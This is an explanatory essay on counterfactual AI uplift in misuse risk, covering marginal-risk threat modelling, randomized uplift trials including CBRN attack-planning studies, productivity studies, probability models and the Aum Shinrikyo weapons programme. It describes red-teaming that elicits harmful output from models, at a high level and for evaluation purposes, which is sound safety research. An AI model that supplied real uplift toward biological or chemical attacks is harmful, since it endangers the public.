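# Does AI make dangerous projects easier or make them possible? Counterfactual uplift and how it is tested

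## What it means for a tool to make the difference

Counterfactual uplift is the difference between what a person achieves with an AI tool and what the same person would have achieved without it. The idea comes up in debates about the misuse of large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that answer questions and, in newer versions, carry out tasks, and developers have built safety rules around it. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), an issue brief from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, compared the published frameworks of six developers, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. It found slight variations on the question of whether a model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, "compared to other available resources". Answering that question requires some idea of what would have happened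 without the model.

Suppose two people, Marta and Colin, each use the same chatbot to finish the same dangerous project. Marta is patient and has some training. Without the chatbot, she would have read more papers, made more mistakes and finished a month later. Colin would have got stuck in the second week and given up. Both would tell an interviewer that the chatbot helped a great deal, and their chat logs might look much alike.

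The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same person or project without the tool: for Marta a later success, for Colin a failure. The chatbot was a convenience to Marta, meaning help that saves time or effort on a project whose outcome would have been the same anyway. To Colin it was enabling, meaning help without which a project that succeeded would have failed. Uplift covers both cases, since a month saved and a project finished are both changes in what someone achieves. But only Colin's case adds a finished project to the world that would not otherwise be there. (A month can matter too, if Marta's money is about to run out or the police are about to knock. Then it was never mere convenience.)

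Whether the chatbot makes the difference has no definite answer until we specify what Colin could use without it, such as a search engine, a library, last year's chatbot, or a friend with a degree. The resources allowed to the person without the chatbot are called the baseline. Changing the baseline can change whether the chatbot makes a project possible or only makes it easier.

### Harmful answers and public answers

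A chat log in which a model explains a dangerous step is not by itself evidence of uplift. The answer may be wrong, Colin may be unable to act on it, or a search engine might have given him the same information in five minutes. In each case, the project would have turned out the same without the model.

Much safety testing still examines only what the model says. In red-teaming, testers attack a model to draw harmful output from it, and much of their skill lies in elicitation, which means getting the model to show its full ability. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, object that these exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, so nobody learns whether a user could do anything with it. They add that red-team reports rarely compare the results with what a motivated person could do using ordinary web search. Drawing on its own early tests, Anthropic,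 the developer of the Claude models, called in *Frontier Threats Red Teaming for AI Safety* for experiments that measure how much LLMs speed up progress towards harm compared with, for example, a search engine. *Propaganda or Science*, a polemical forum post, traces the biological-risk citations in a policy paper opposing powerful open-source models. It concludes that, apart from statements by Anthropic based on unpublished data, they all rest on one "experiment" without a control group.

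Anthropic argued in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that a model may add something even when the information is already on the internet. The internet is full of contradictory and misleading material, and a website cannot help someone in real time when an unfamiliar process goes wrong. A capable model might sort the reliable material from the unreliable. It might also supply some tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing.

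Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* gives a small, harmless example. Its writer, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a half-remembered protein in a public database and understood little of the results page. A chatbot could explain the terms, but the writer thought that someone without more expertise would still need an exhausting amount of effort to put the pieces together into anything usable. Understanding a page is one of several obstacles, so a tool that removes it may not move the project forward. Whether a public fact counts as uplift therefore depends on the person. It would help Marta little, because she would have found and understood it anyway, but it might help Colin a lot.

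### The marginal risk framework

Much of the present vocabulary goes back to a dispute about open foundation models, general-purpose AI models whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) so that anyone can download and alter them. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued that the dispute had become so contentious partly because researchers were analysing different pieces of the problem under different assumptions. They proposed a common question. How much risk does the model add to what closed models, or existing technology such as web search, already allow? They called that quantity marginal risk. To estimate it they adapted threat modelling from computer security, in six steps:

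1. Name the threat: who would misuse the model, with what resources, and how. A lone hacker and a state agency work differently, and "cyberattacks" covers several threats that need separate analysis.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers had automated tools for finding software flaws long before LLMs, for example.
3. Describe the existing defences, both technical (spam filters) and legal (laws against distributing certain material).
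4. Look for evidence of what the model adds, given that risk and those defences. A model that repeats biological information from Wikipedia duplicates an existing risk. A scam email that a filter would catch, whoever or whatever wrote it, adds little either. New risk appears where the model does something that older tools could not, or where it produces so much material that it swamps the defence.
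5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against the addition. Defenders can change what they do, sometimes with the help of the same models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve and how cheap they will become to run.

Kapoor and colleagues assessed the marginal risk of open models in two cases. They judged it low for automated searches for software flaws. They knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with such models, and defenders could run the same searches. They were judging the models of February 2024, and they assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. They judged the marginal risk considerable for digitally altered sexual images of real people. Photo-editing software had made such images possible for years, but a specially adapted open model made them much easier for non-experts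 to produce, and many such models could run on a phone or a laptop. The second case shows that making a task more convenient can also enable people who previously could not do it.

They also applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They said these six studies were not necessarily flawed, but did not on their own demonstrate an increase in risk to society. They acknowledge that the framework cannot weigh added risk against the benefits of releasing a model, or deal with dangers that nobody has thought of.

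The fourth step needs some care because the Wikipedia example holds for a person who could have found and understood the article. A model that explains the article might give someone like Colin real help, and an analyst who checks only whether the text is public will miss that.

The word "marginal" almost immediately caused confusion. Under a blog post by Kapoor, Bommasani and three co-authors about the paper, one reader objected that victims would hardly agree that the risks were low, and mentioned a company that had lost $25 million to a faked video call from its finance chief. The authors' side replied that "marginal" meant risk compared with closed models and other technology such as the internet, not that the risk was small. Economists use the word in the same way, since a marginal cost is the cost of one more unit and may be enormous. Another reader asked why Hazell's 2023 study of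 targeted phishing emails had not counted as evidence of marginal risk, when it showed that LLMs could help write such emails at scale. The reply was that the study had not shown that the emails got past existing defences, or that open models were worse in this respect than closed ones.

Later work has quantified the scheme. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from a "baseline risk", the risk of a scenario in which nobody uses an LLM, and estimates it from historical frequencies, past incidents and expert review. Marginal risk is the risk that LLM use adds to this baseline. The method does not fit scenarios in which humans lose control of an AI system as well, because those scenarios cannot occur without the AI.

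### Several meanings of "uplift"

People who study uplift do not agree on what the word means. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares how four organisations use it. The research institute RAND uses it for any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Security Institute uses it for studies of how bad actors might carry out harmful tasks with AI. Anthropic uses it similarly, with a focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but does not define a method. OpenAI seldom used the term, and then only for the improvement of one model version over another, with no human in the comparison. In marketing, "uplift modelling" is an unrelated statistical technique for predicting which individuals will respond most to an intervention.

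*Principles and Guidelines* objects in its glossary that "uplift" presupposes an improvement. AI can also leave people's results unchanged or make them worse, for instance by giving them confidence in a wrong approach. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends "treatment effect", the difference between a person's result with the tool and the same person's result without it, which can be positive, zero or negative. The word "uplift" is probably too well established to go away, but it is safer to read it in this neutral sense. The glossary also notes that some writers use "baseline" for a group without AI, while others use it for a measurement of the same people before they got the tool. If Colin does better with the tool in March than he did without it in February, he may have learned something in between.

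In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory write that the notion of uplift "is not well defined" and separate knowledge-based uplift from what they call real uplift. Someone who writes a better plan with AI has gained knowledge, while real uplift means that an untrained person becomes able to do the laboratory work competently. The gap between the two can be large.

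Vaccaro and colleagues offer a formula. Harmful capability uplift, in their definition, is the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already enable, and they measure it as a ratio:

U = (performance of people with AI) / (performance of people without AI)

U = 1 means no change, and U = 5 means that performance is five times as high. If people without AI score zero, the ratio becomes infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a "novel-capability flag", a sign that the tool has turned someone incapable, like Colin, into a threat. A finite value is harder to interpret because performance can be measured in any way, including by speed. If the measure is tasks per week, U = 5 may mean only that the tool is convenient. If it is the share of people who succeed, U = 5 may mean a rise from 1% to 5% or from 20% to 100%.

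Industry documents also mix the two ideas. The Frontier Model Forum describes uplift as help that takes people "beyond what would otherwise be possible", which is enabling. The same brief counts help that meaningfully reduces the expertise, resources or time that low-skilled actors need, which could mean either enabling a project or making it easier. Meta has drawn the line more explicitly. Its framework uses thresholds, which are levels of measured capability or uplift at which a developer or regulator requires action. Version 1.1 of Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) reserved the critical level for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and placed a model that gave significant uplift without enabling such a scenario one level lower. In a later version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the central test is whether a model could "substantially contribute" to such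 a scenario, and unique enabling remains one of two ways to reach the critical level. The newer test is easier to meet and addresses less directly whether the scenario would have happened anyway.

### How a randomized trial works

Nobody can run Colin's project twice, once with the chatbot and once without, so a randomized controlled trial compares groups instead. Researchers recruit participants and randomly assign them either to a group that has the AI or to a control group that does the same task with only the baseline resources. If participants chose for themselves, the keener or more skilled might all pick the AI, and researchers couldn't tell whether it had caused their better results. With enough participants, random assignment puts people like Marta and people like Colin in both groups in similar proportions, so the control group's results show roughly how the AI group would have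 done without AI.

For the Los Alamos pilot, Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited ten employees of the laboratory who had never done bench work in biology. They were novices, which generally means people with little or no training in the field tested, though each study sets its own limit. Five of the ten, chosen at random, could use the internet and OpenAI's o1, a model from late 2024. The other five had the internet without AI. All ten attempted the same harmless three-day laboratory procedure. Three of the five in the AI group completed it on the first attempt, compared with one of the five in the control group.

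The usual summary of such a result is the risk ratio, the success rate with the tool divided by the success rate without it. The term comes from medicine, and "risk" here means the chance of the outcome. For the first attempt, the ratio is 60% divided by 20%, or 3. Those who failed could then try again after brief guidance from an expert, which brought the totals to four of five with the tool and three of five without it, a ratio of about 1.3.

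A ratio of 3 is weak evidence that the AI helped, because the pilot was so small. Suppose the AI did nothing, and the same four people would have succeeded in either group. Those four successes could fall among the ten places in 210 ways, and in 55 of them three or more land in the AI group. Luck alone would therefore produce a result at least this favourable to AI about 26% of the time. This figure is a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the tool has no effect. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 5%, and the pilot's is far above that. The pilot doesn't show that the AI was useless either, because it had little statistical power, which is the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect exists. With five people in each group, it could reliably detect only a huge difference.

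Researchers disagree about how strict the threshold for statistical significance should be, and whether to use one at all. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a p-value below 0.5% for new causal claims, on the grounds that false positives set bad precedents in a young field. Vaccaro and colleagues keep the 5% limit but want far larger studies, because they consider missing a dangerous effect worse than a false alarm. Romero-Severson and colleagues would drop formal significance tests from uplift studies. They argue that people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and that detailed records of where each person got stuck are more useful. Such records can show how a tool helps but are weak evidence of how much it helps, and a developer deciding on a release needs to know both.

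Scoring can spoil an otherwise fair trial. The pilot used a laboratory instrument to determine whether the final product was present. Where experts grade written plans, as in the trials that Anthropic describes, a grader who knows which plans came from the AI group may unintentionally score them higher or lower. Blinded scoring prevents this by hiding from graders which group produced each plan.

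Vaccaro and colleagues would add a third condition, in which the AI does the task alone, to the usual two. Without it, researchers cannot tell a person who worked with the model from one who just copied its answer. Even a large, well-scored trial compares success rates between groups, so it can show that more people succeeded with the tool, but not which of them, like Colin, would have failed without it.

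## When saving time changes whether a project succeeds

Saving time can change a project's outcome in several ways. The worked examples use simple arithmetic to show how large each effect could be and the conditions it requires. Their probabilities and durations are illustrative, not estimates for any real project.

### A race against interruption

A project can end early because the police arrest someone, the money runs out or the person loses interest. Suppose that every week the project has the same small chance of reaching completion, at a rate a, and the same small chance of interruption, at a rate b. Whichever comes first settles the outcome. When one of them does occur, the odds that it is completion are a to b, so the chance of success is:

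P = a / (a + b)

Doubling a doubles the odds of success, but the effect on the chance of success depends on the starting chance. A chance of 1% becomes about 2%, 50% becomes 67%, and 90% becomes 95%. The gain is largest, at about 17 percentage points, for projects that start between 40% and 50%, and small for those that were already almost certain to fail or succeed.

The formula also roughly estimates how many users are in Marta's position and how many in Colin's. Suppose the tool halves the time each project needs and doesn't change when the interruption comes. If P is the chance of success without the tool, then a share (1 − P)/2 of the projects that succeed with the tool would have failed without it. If P is 90%, that share is 5%, and the other 95% of successful users only saved time. If P is 1%, the share is almost half.

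A constant a suits a project that depends on a lucky break, such as an experiment repeated until it works. But it implies that a person six months into the project is no closer to the end than a beginner, which is wrong for many kinds of work. Some projects, such as building a wall, involve a fixed amount of work. If that work takes a time T and interruptions still come at rate b, the chance of finishing is e^(−bT). Halving T changes that chance to its square root.

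| Chance of success without the tool | If the tool doubles a constant rate of finishing | If the tool halves a fixed amount of working time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 10% |
| 50% | 67% | 71% |
| 90% | 95% | 95% |

The two assumptions give almost the same answer for projects that would probably have succeeded anyway, but their answers differ by a factor of five for a project that was unlikely to succeed. Knowing that a tool makes people twice as fast is therefore not enough to work out how much it changes an unlikely project's chance of success.

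Both versions hold b fixed, but b may change. Attention from neighbours or the police may depend on the number of attempts rather than the number of weeks. In that case, someone who makes twice as many attempts a week doubles both a and b, and the chance of success under the first formula stays the same. Visible progress may also keep a person interested for longer, which lowers b. If there is a hard deadline, such as the end of a lease, saving time matters only if the person would otherwise miss it. Saving one month lets Marta finish if she needs twelve months and has eleven and a half, but makes no difference if she has thirteen. If a person has no chance of finishing, a is zero, and doubling it changes nothing. A laboratory trial in which the AI group finishes a step sooner therefore doesn't show by itself whether AI makes a project more likely to succeed.

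Wrong advice wastes time, and averages can hide the damage. Suppose a job takes exactly ten weeks without a tool. With the tool, four people in five need only five weeks, but wrong advice misleads the fifth, who needs thirty. The average is still ten weeks, so a study that reported average time saved would find no effect. The success rate can change anyway. If a constant risk of interruption would stop half of these projects without the tool, the tool raises the success rate from 50% to 59%, because the four quick projects gain more than the slow one loses. If the only threat is a deadline at twelve weeks, the tool lowers the success rate from 100% to 80%.

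### Whether AI saves time at all

People can also be mistaken about whether a tool saves them time. Software is useful for studying this because researchers can measure both the speed of the work and its results.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized controlled trial at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced programmers listed real tasks they wanted to do on large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The trial's 246 tasks averaged two hours each. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with two Claude models of the time.

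The jobs took the programmers 19% longer with AI. Before starting, they had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had saved them 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were even less accurate, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The slowdown is not measured very precisely. Its confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 2% to 39% more time. That imprecision does not easily explain why the programmers believed AI had sped them up. Any of them might have told an interviewer in good faith that AI had saved them a fifth of their time.

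Screen recordings give some idea of where the time went. With AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Becker and colleagues call these explanations suggestive because the trial was too small to test each one separately.

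They also warn against generalising. These programmers knew their projects extremely well, the projects were old and complicated, and AI slowed people more on jobs they knew better. AI could still greatly speed up someone working on unfamiliar code. Colin is closer to that case because he knows little about his project.

Models have since improved, and METR (2026) tried to repeat the measurement with newer tools. The second experiment began in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 jobs. For the ten people who returned from the first trial, jobs took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 newcomers, they took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so neither result rules out AI having no effect on speed.

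METR considers both numbers unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some jobs in case they were randomly assigned to do them without AI. One avoided jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty by hand, so the experiment missed jobs on which AI might have saved the most time. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder, and people who ran several AI agents at once had difficulty saying how long any one job had taken. METR thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data only very weak evidence of how much more.

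### The steps that stay slow

A real saving shrinks when it applies to only part of the work. If a tool makes a fraction f of the work s times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If a tool makes the steps that take 40% of a project's time four times faster, those steps take 10% of the original time and the others still take 60%. The project then takes 70% of the original time, so it runs 1.43 times as fast. Even if the tool made those steps instant, the project would run only 1.67 times as fast. If completion and interruption each occur at a constant rate, running 1.43 times as fast raises a 50% chance of finishing before being interrupted to 59%. Making every step four times faster would raise it to 80%.

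Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, and Dubach (2026) applies it to programming. He estimates that writing code is 25% to 35% of the work of making software, so writing code twice as fast would speed up the whole process by about 14% to 21%.

The calculation assumes that the steps happen one after another and that the slow ones still take as long as before. If two steps run at the same time, speeding up the shorter one saves no time. Speeding up one step can also lengthen another, as when someone has to check ten drafts instead of two. If someone drops or automates a slow step, the whole project speeds up by more than the formula allows.

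One company did something close to the last of these. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the product. By April 2026 the average active developer was producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025.

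Part of that rise had other causes. He and colleagues compared developers' output with their own earlier output and with that of coworkers in the same month. Their main estimate was that AI use had multiplied output by 1.46. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Two stricter statistical methods gave gains of about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

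The median pull request nearly doubled in size, so smaller pull requests don't explain the gain. The added work leaned towards new features and bug fixes rather than routine maintenance, and longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. But none of these checks measures what the extra code achieved, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

Review was the slow step. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer faced about twice the load. The firm moved much of the reviewing to AI. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human reviewers also approved more changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality,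 although that measure could have missed slower damage.

Someone working on a dangerous project might check their work less in the same way. That saves time if the work was right, but if it was wrong, they find out later or never.

Among developers who use AI tools, the amount of code has grown much more than the number of finished products. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. With all three generations of tools in use, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own, lines of code rose to about 17 times their earlier level. Commits, which are saved sets of changes, rose to 2.8 times, the number of projects a developer worked on to 1.5 times, and releases,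 the versions that users can install, to 1.3 times.

So commits rose by 180% while releases rose by 30%. A researcher who measured only the coding would have greatly overestimated the change in what reached users. Measuring only releases would have hidden how much the work had changed.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a formula for how much of a gain at one stage reaches the next, if people put the same effort into the next stage as before:

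G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

A is the factor by which output at the earlier stage grows, and G is the resulting factor at the later stage. θ measures how strongly the later stage depends on the earlier one. If θ is 0.5, a 1% rise in code gives roughly a 0.5% rise in whatever developers make from it. The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how well extra output from the earlier stage can replace human effort at the later stage. A value above 1 means it replaces effort well. Demirer and colleagues find that their data fit a value of 0.25, which means it replaces effort badly.

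With σ at 0.25 and θ at an illustrative value of 0.5, doubling the code raises output at the next stage by 21%, and an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%. Most of the possible gain comes from the first doubling. After that, human effort at the next stage limits output.

The formula keeps that effort fixed, but developers who save time on coding can spend it on reviewing or planning. The study was also observational, and it measured software quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads. The exact elasticity probably doesn't carry over to a laboratory, but the general point doesn't depend on it. If one stage relies on scarce human work, there is a limit to how much help with an earlier stage can achieve.

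The amount of work that AI does can also mislead about how much it adds to output. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognise AI-written code, ran it over more than 30 million commits, and estimated that AI was writing 29% of new Python functions in the United States. The accompanying dataset, *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), gives an estimated increase of only 3.6% in output, measured in code contributions. People would presumably have written most of the AI-written code themselves without AI.

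### Steps that all have to succeed

So far we have assumed that every step is possible and the tool only changes how long it takes. But steps can fail, and a project may need all of them to work. If the steps are independent, their probabilities multiply, so a project with five steps that each have a 50% chance of working has about a 3% chance of success. A tool that raises three of those steps to 90% raises the project's chance to about 18%, roughly six times as high. If the tool never turns a success into a failure, about five in six of the successful projects would have failed without it, which puts their users in Colin's position.

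If one of the two remaining steps is impossible for this person, their chance of finishing the project is zero with or without the tool, however much it helps with the other three. A study that tested only those three steps would find that the share of people completing all of them rose from about 13% to 73%, but it would not show that nobody could finish the project.

Steps are often not independent. Suppose half of a group has a general skill that gets them through all five steps, and the other half fails every step. Each step still has a 50% success rate, but the project's success rate is 50% instead of 3%. If the tool again raises three steps to 90%, by getting most of the unskilled people through them, those people still fail the other two steps. The project's success rate therefore stays at 50%, whereas the same improvements in the separate steps raised it sixfold when the steps were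 independent.

A tool that only saves time could still make a project more likely to succeed by leaving room for second attempts. A step that works half the time works 75% of the time if there is time for two attempts, so a project that needs five such steps has a 24% chance of success instead of 3%. This applies when failures come from bad luck or clumsiness. A person who fails because of a misunderstanding will probably repeat the mistake.

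Wrong advice can delay a project or make it fail. If a chatbot wrongly assures someone that a step has worked, the person moves on and never makes the second attempt that might have saved the project. The tool has then lowered that step's chance of success, even as it raised the others. Because these probabilities multiply, a tool that raises three steps to 90% but lowers a fourth from 50% to 10% leaves the project with just under a 4% chance of success, barely better than without help.

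### Less effort, more people trying

Some people could finish a project but never start it because it would take a year. If a tool cuts that to a month, a few of them may start. The expected number of successes is the number of people who try multiplied by the chance that each succeeds. If the number who try rises from 100 to 300 and each still has a 1% chance, the expected number of successes rises from one to three.

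The newcomers may well be less committed or less able than the people who would have tried anyway. Suppose each of the extra 200 has only a 0.2% chance of success. Together they add 0.4 expected successes, raising the total by 40% to 1.4, even though the overall success rate falls from 1% to below 0.5%. A randomized trial would not detect this effect because it gives the task to everyone it recruits, so it doesn't measure how many people decide to try.

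For these newcomers, there is almost no difference between making a project easier and making it possible. The tool only made the work less tiresome, but there would have been no project without it.

A tool can save effort without saving time. AI slowed down the programmers in Becker and colleagues' trial, but some said that working with it took less effort, and most of those METR had given Cursor kept using it after the study. A tool like that could attract people to a project even if it delayed them.

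There is some evidence from software that people use AI to take on work they used to leave alone. In the company that He and colleagues studied, managers increased their output most when they adopted AI, by about 86%, compared with 27% to 42% for engineers at various levels, though the comparison included only 42 managers. He and colleagues think that AI let managers who had written little code contribute more. Daniotti and colleagues also tentatively suggest, based on their dataset, that programmers using AI move more readily into new areas of software.

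More attempts did not lead to more success in the app stores, at least at first. Demirer and colleagues tracked new applications on four large marketplaces. Since mid-2025, new apps have appeared much faster on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, somewhat faster on Google Play, and at about the old pace on SourceForge. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four, and a growing share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience. We can't tell from the data whether the extra apps are poor or users need longer to discover them.

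The comparison with apps is limited because dangerous projects do not compete for customers. A thousand extra apps may only divide up the same hours of users' attention, but the success of one dangerous project does not reduce the opportunity for another to succeed.

However, more attempts could overwhelm investigators and lower each attacker's risk of arrest, or could produce so many clumsy failures that investigators start looking harder. People may also switch to the easier project from one that would have done more harm. Saving eleven months of work adds attempts only from people whom the effort was holding back, and most people have no wish to carry out an attack.

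### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried for several years to kill people with biological weapons and had a great deal of money to do it, but it failed. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes its work in the 1990s as the most extensive known non-government biological weapons programme. By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan. It was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons and built large facilities for making them. The head of the biological programme had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had done doctoral work in virology. The cult released what it had made on several occasions, and as far as anyone can tell, the releases harmed no one.

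Interruption played some part. In autumn 1990 the police arrested three of the cult's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The arrests led the others to expect a raid, so they dismantled the weapons facilities, and the biological work did not resume in earnest until 1992. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), a study led by the former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig, drew on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the cult. Fox News quotes its conclusion: "Terrorists need time; time will be used for trial and error". The study adds that trial and error carries risk and, in this case, provoked disruption.

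But the authorities interfered surprisingly little. When neighbours complained of a smell from one of the cult's buildings in 1993, police took samples, but nobody tested them until 1995. According to Lawfare, the police had evidence that the cult was producing chemical weapons but could not prosecute, because no Japanese law specifically banned making poison gas. In terms of the race, b was low for years at a time, but the programme still failed because a was close to zero.

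The cult did not understand its own materials. Bleek thinks it most likely never obtained organisms that could do what it wanted, yet it produced hundreds of tonnes of liquid. It tested one product on animals, which showed no ill effects, and released the liquid anyway. Faster production would only have given the cult more ineffective liquid.

Much of what the programme lacked was tacit knowledge. Bleek notes that its head had no experience of this sort with bacteria, despite years of university study. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news report carried by the Center for a New American Security, which published the study, Danzig says that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", while a suitably trained person can make chemical weapons by following a recipe. Not everyone draws the contrast so sharply. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*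 cites scholars who find tacit knowledge in every science, and even in using a bread machine that comes with a manual.

The programme also shows how the chances of success at each step multiply. Bleek argues that even if the cult had overcome the obstacle that probably stopped it, it would have faced others. It would have struggled to grow the organisms. Its members would almost certainly have exposed themselves to the material while producing and releasing it, and its crude equipment would have reached few people outside the cult. Help with any one of these steps would have left the overall chance of success near zero.

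The cult's own organisation was a further obstacle that advice perhaps could not have removed. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, argues that a paranoid, fantasy-prone and sometimes violent group is poorly suited to sound scientific judgement. Members ignored the results of their own animal tests, so they might have ignored a chatbot's advice too. Bleek blames bungling at least as much as the difficulty of the task, and thinks a later group might be less inept. The case is therefore good evidence that time and money are not enough, but much weaker evidence about what a careful group could do.

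The same cult did succeed with chemical weapons. After many setbacks, it released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Danzig compared such groups to people playing Russian roulette, who keep pulling the trigger until they reach a loaded chamber. But repeated attempts lead to success only if one of them can work. As a rule of thumb, Yuki and colleagues suggest that conventional bombs take days to make, chemical weapons weeks, biological weapons months, and nuclear weapons years, so Aum's biologists had far more time than they should have needed.

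The cult at first pursued both chemical and biological weapons, but eventually pursued only chemical ones. Bleek reports that its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to lure groups like his into wasting their efforts. If a tool had made the biological work feel easier without supplying what was missing, the cult might have continued it longer, and it is not obvious that more people would have died.

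## What a trial can show about who was enabled

A randomized trial cannot pick out the people like Colin, but the success rates of its two groups together limit how many such people there can be. To find the limits, imagine that every participant has two possible outcomes, one with the tool and one without it. That gives four types of people:

- Marta succeeds either way.
- Colin succeeds only with the tool.
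- Ruth fails either way.
- Owen succeeds only without the tool. He would have finished with a textbook, but the chatbot gives him wrong advice and he follows it.

Epidemiologists have long sorted patients in the same way. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* traces the scheme to a 1986 paper by Greenland and Robins, who classified people by how they respond to an exposure such as smoking. Some fall ill either way, some stay well either way, and the exposure causes or prevents illness in the rest. They called people who get the outcome regardless "doomed", a group that would include Marta.

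A person's type depends on when the study ends. Marta would have finished a month later without the chatbot. If the trial ends during that month, she would have failed without the tool, so she is the same type as Colin. If the trial runs longer, she succeeds either way, and a count of successes doesn't show the month she saved. *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* describes the same problem in medicine. An exposed person dies earlier than an unexposed twin would, but both deaths fall within the study period, so the numbers of deaths match and the risk ratio doesn't show the harm.

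No trial can observe how one person would do both with and without an AI model, because whichever attempt comes second benefits from the first. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study at Amazon that came about as close as a trial can. In the study, 527 people with little relevant training wrote plans for hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and experts graded the plans. One group planned without the model on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second. Comparing the two days shows how much the plans improved, but some of the improvement may have come from the second day of work, since no group revised its plans without the model.

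### How many people the tool enabled

Suppose that 10% of people succeed without the tool and 25% succeed with it. The 10% consists of Martas, who would succeed either way, and Owens, who would succeed only without the tool. The 25% consists of the same Martas and the Colins, who would succeed only with the tool. Subtracting the 10% from the 25% removes the Martas, so the share of Colins must be 15 percentage points higher than the share of Owens.

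We can't tell from the two rates how many Owens there are. If there are none, 15% of people are Colins. At most, everyone who would succeed without the tool is an Owen, which makes 10% of people Owens, nobody a Marta, and all 25% who succeed with the tool Colins.

| Type | If the tool hurts nobody | If it hurts as many people as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds either way (Marta) | 10% | 0% |
| Succeeds only with the tool (Colin) | 15% | 25% |
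| Fails either way (Ruth) | 75% | 65% |
| Succeeds only without the tool (Owen) | 0% | 10% |

So the tool enabled between 15% and 25% of people. Of the successes in the AI group, at least 15 in every 25, or 60%, needed the tool, and exactly 60% did if the tool never causes someone to fail who would have succeeded without it. In general, when the tool raises the success rate, the lowest possible share is 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the risk ratio, here 2.5.

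Wrong advice is common enough that a tool probably hurts some of its users. Gupta and colleagues found that in at least one of their four domains, using the model from the start and using it to revise an existing plan produced significant changes in opposite directions. Luck can also cause someone to fail with the tool who would have succeeded without it. Suppose that everyone has a 10% chance of success without the tool and a 25% chance with it, and that the two outcomes are independent. Then 22.5% of people would succeed only with the tool and 7.5% only without it, although the tool improved everyone's chances.

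Giving the tool to 100 people adds 15 successes whichever column of the table is true, because each Owen cancels out one Colin. Which column is true could still matter if Colins and Owens would do different amounts of harm. Because the two types cancel out, a trial that finds equal success rates with and without the tool does not prove that the tool enabled nobody. If both rates are 10%, up to 10% of people could be Colins, offset by an equal number of Owens.

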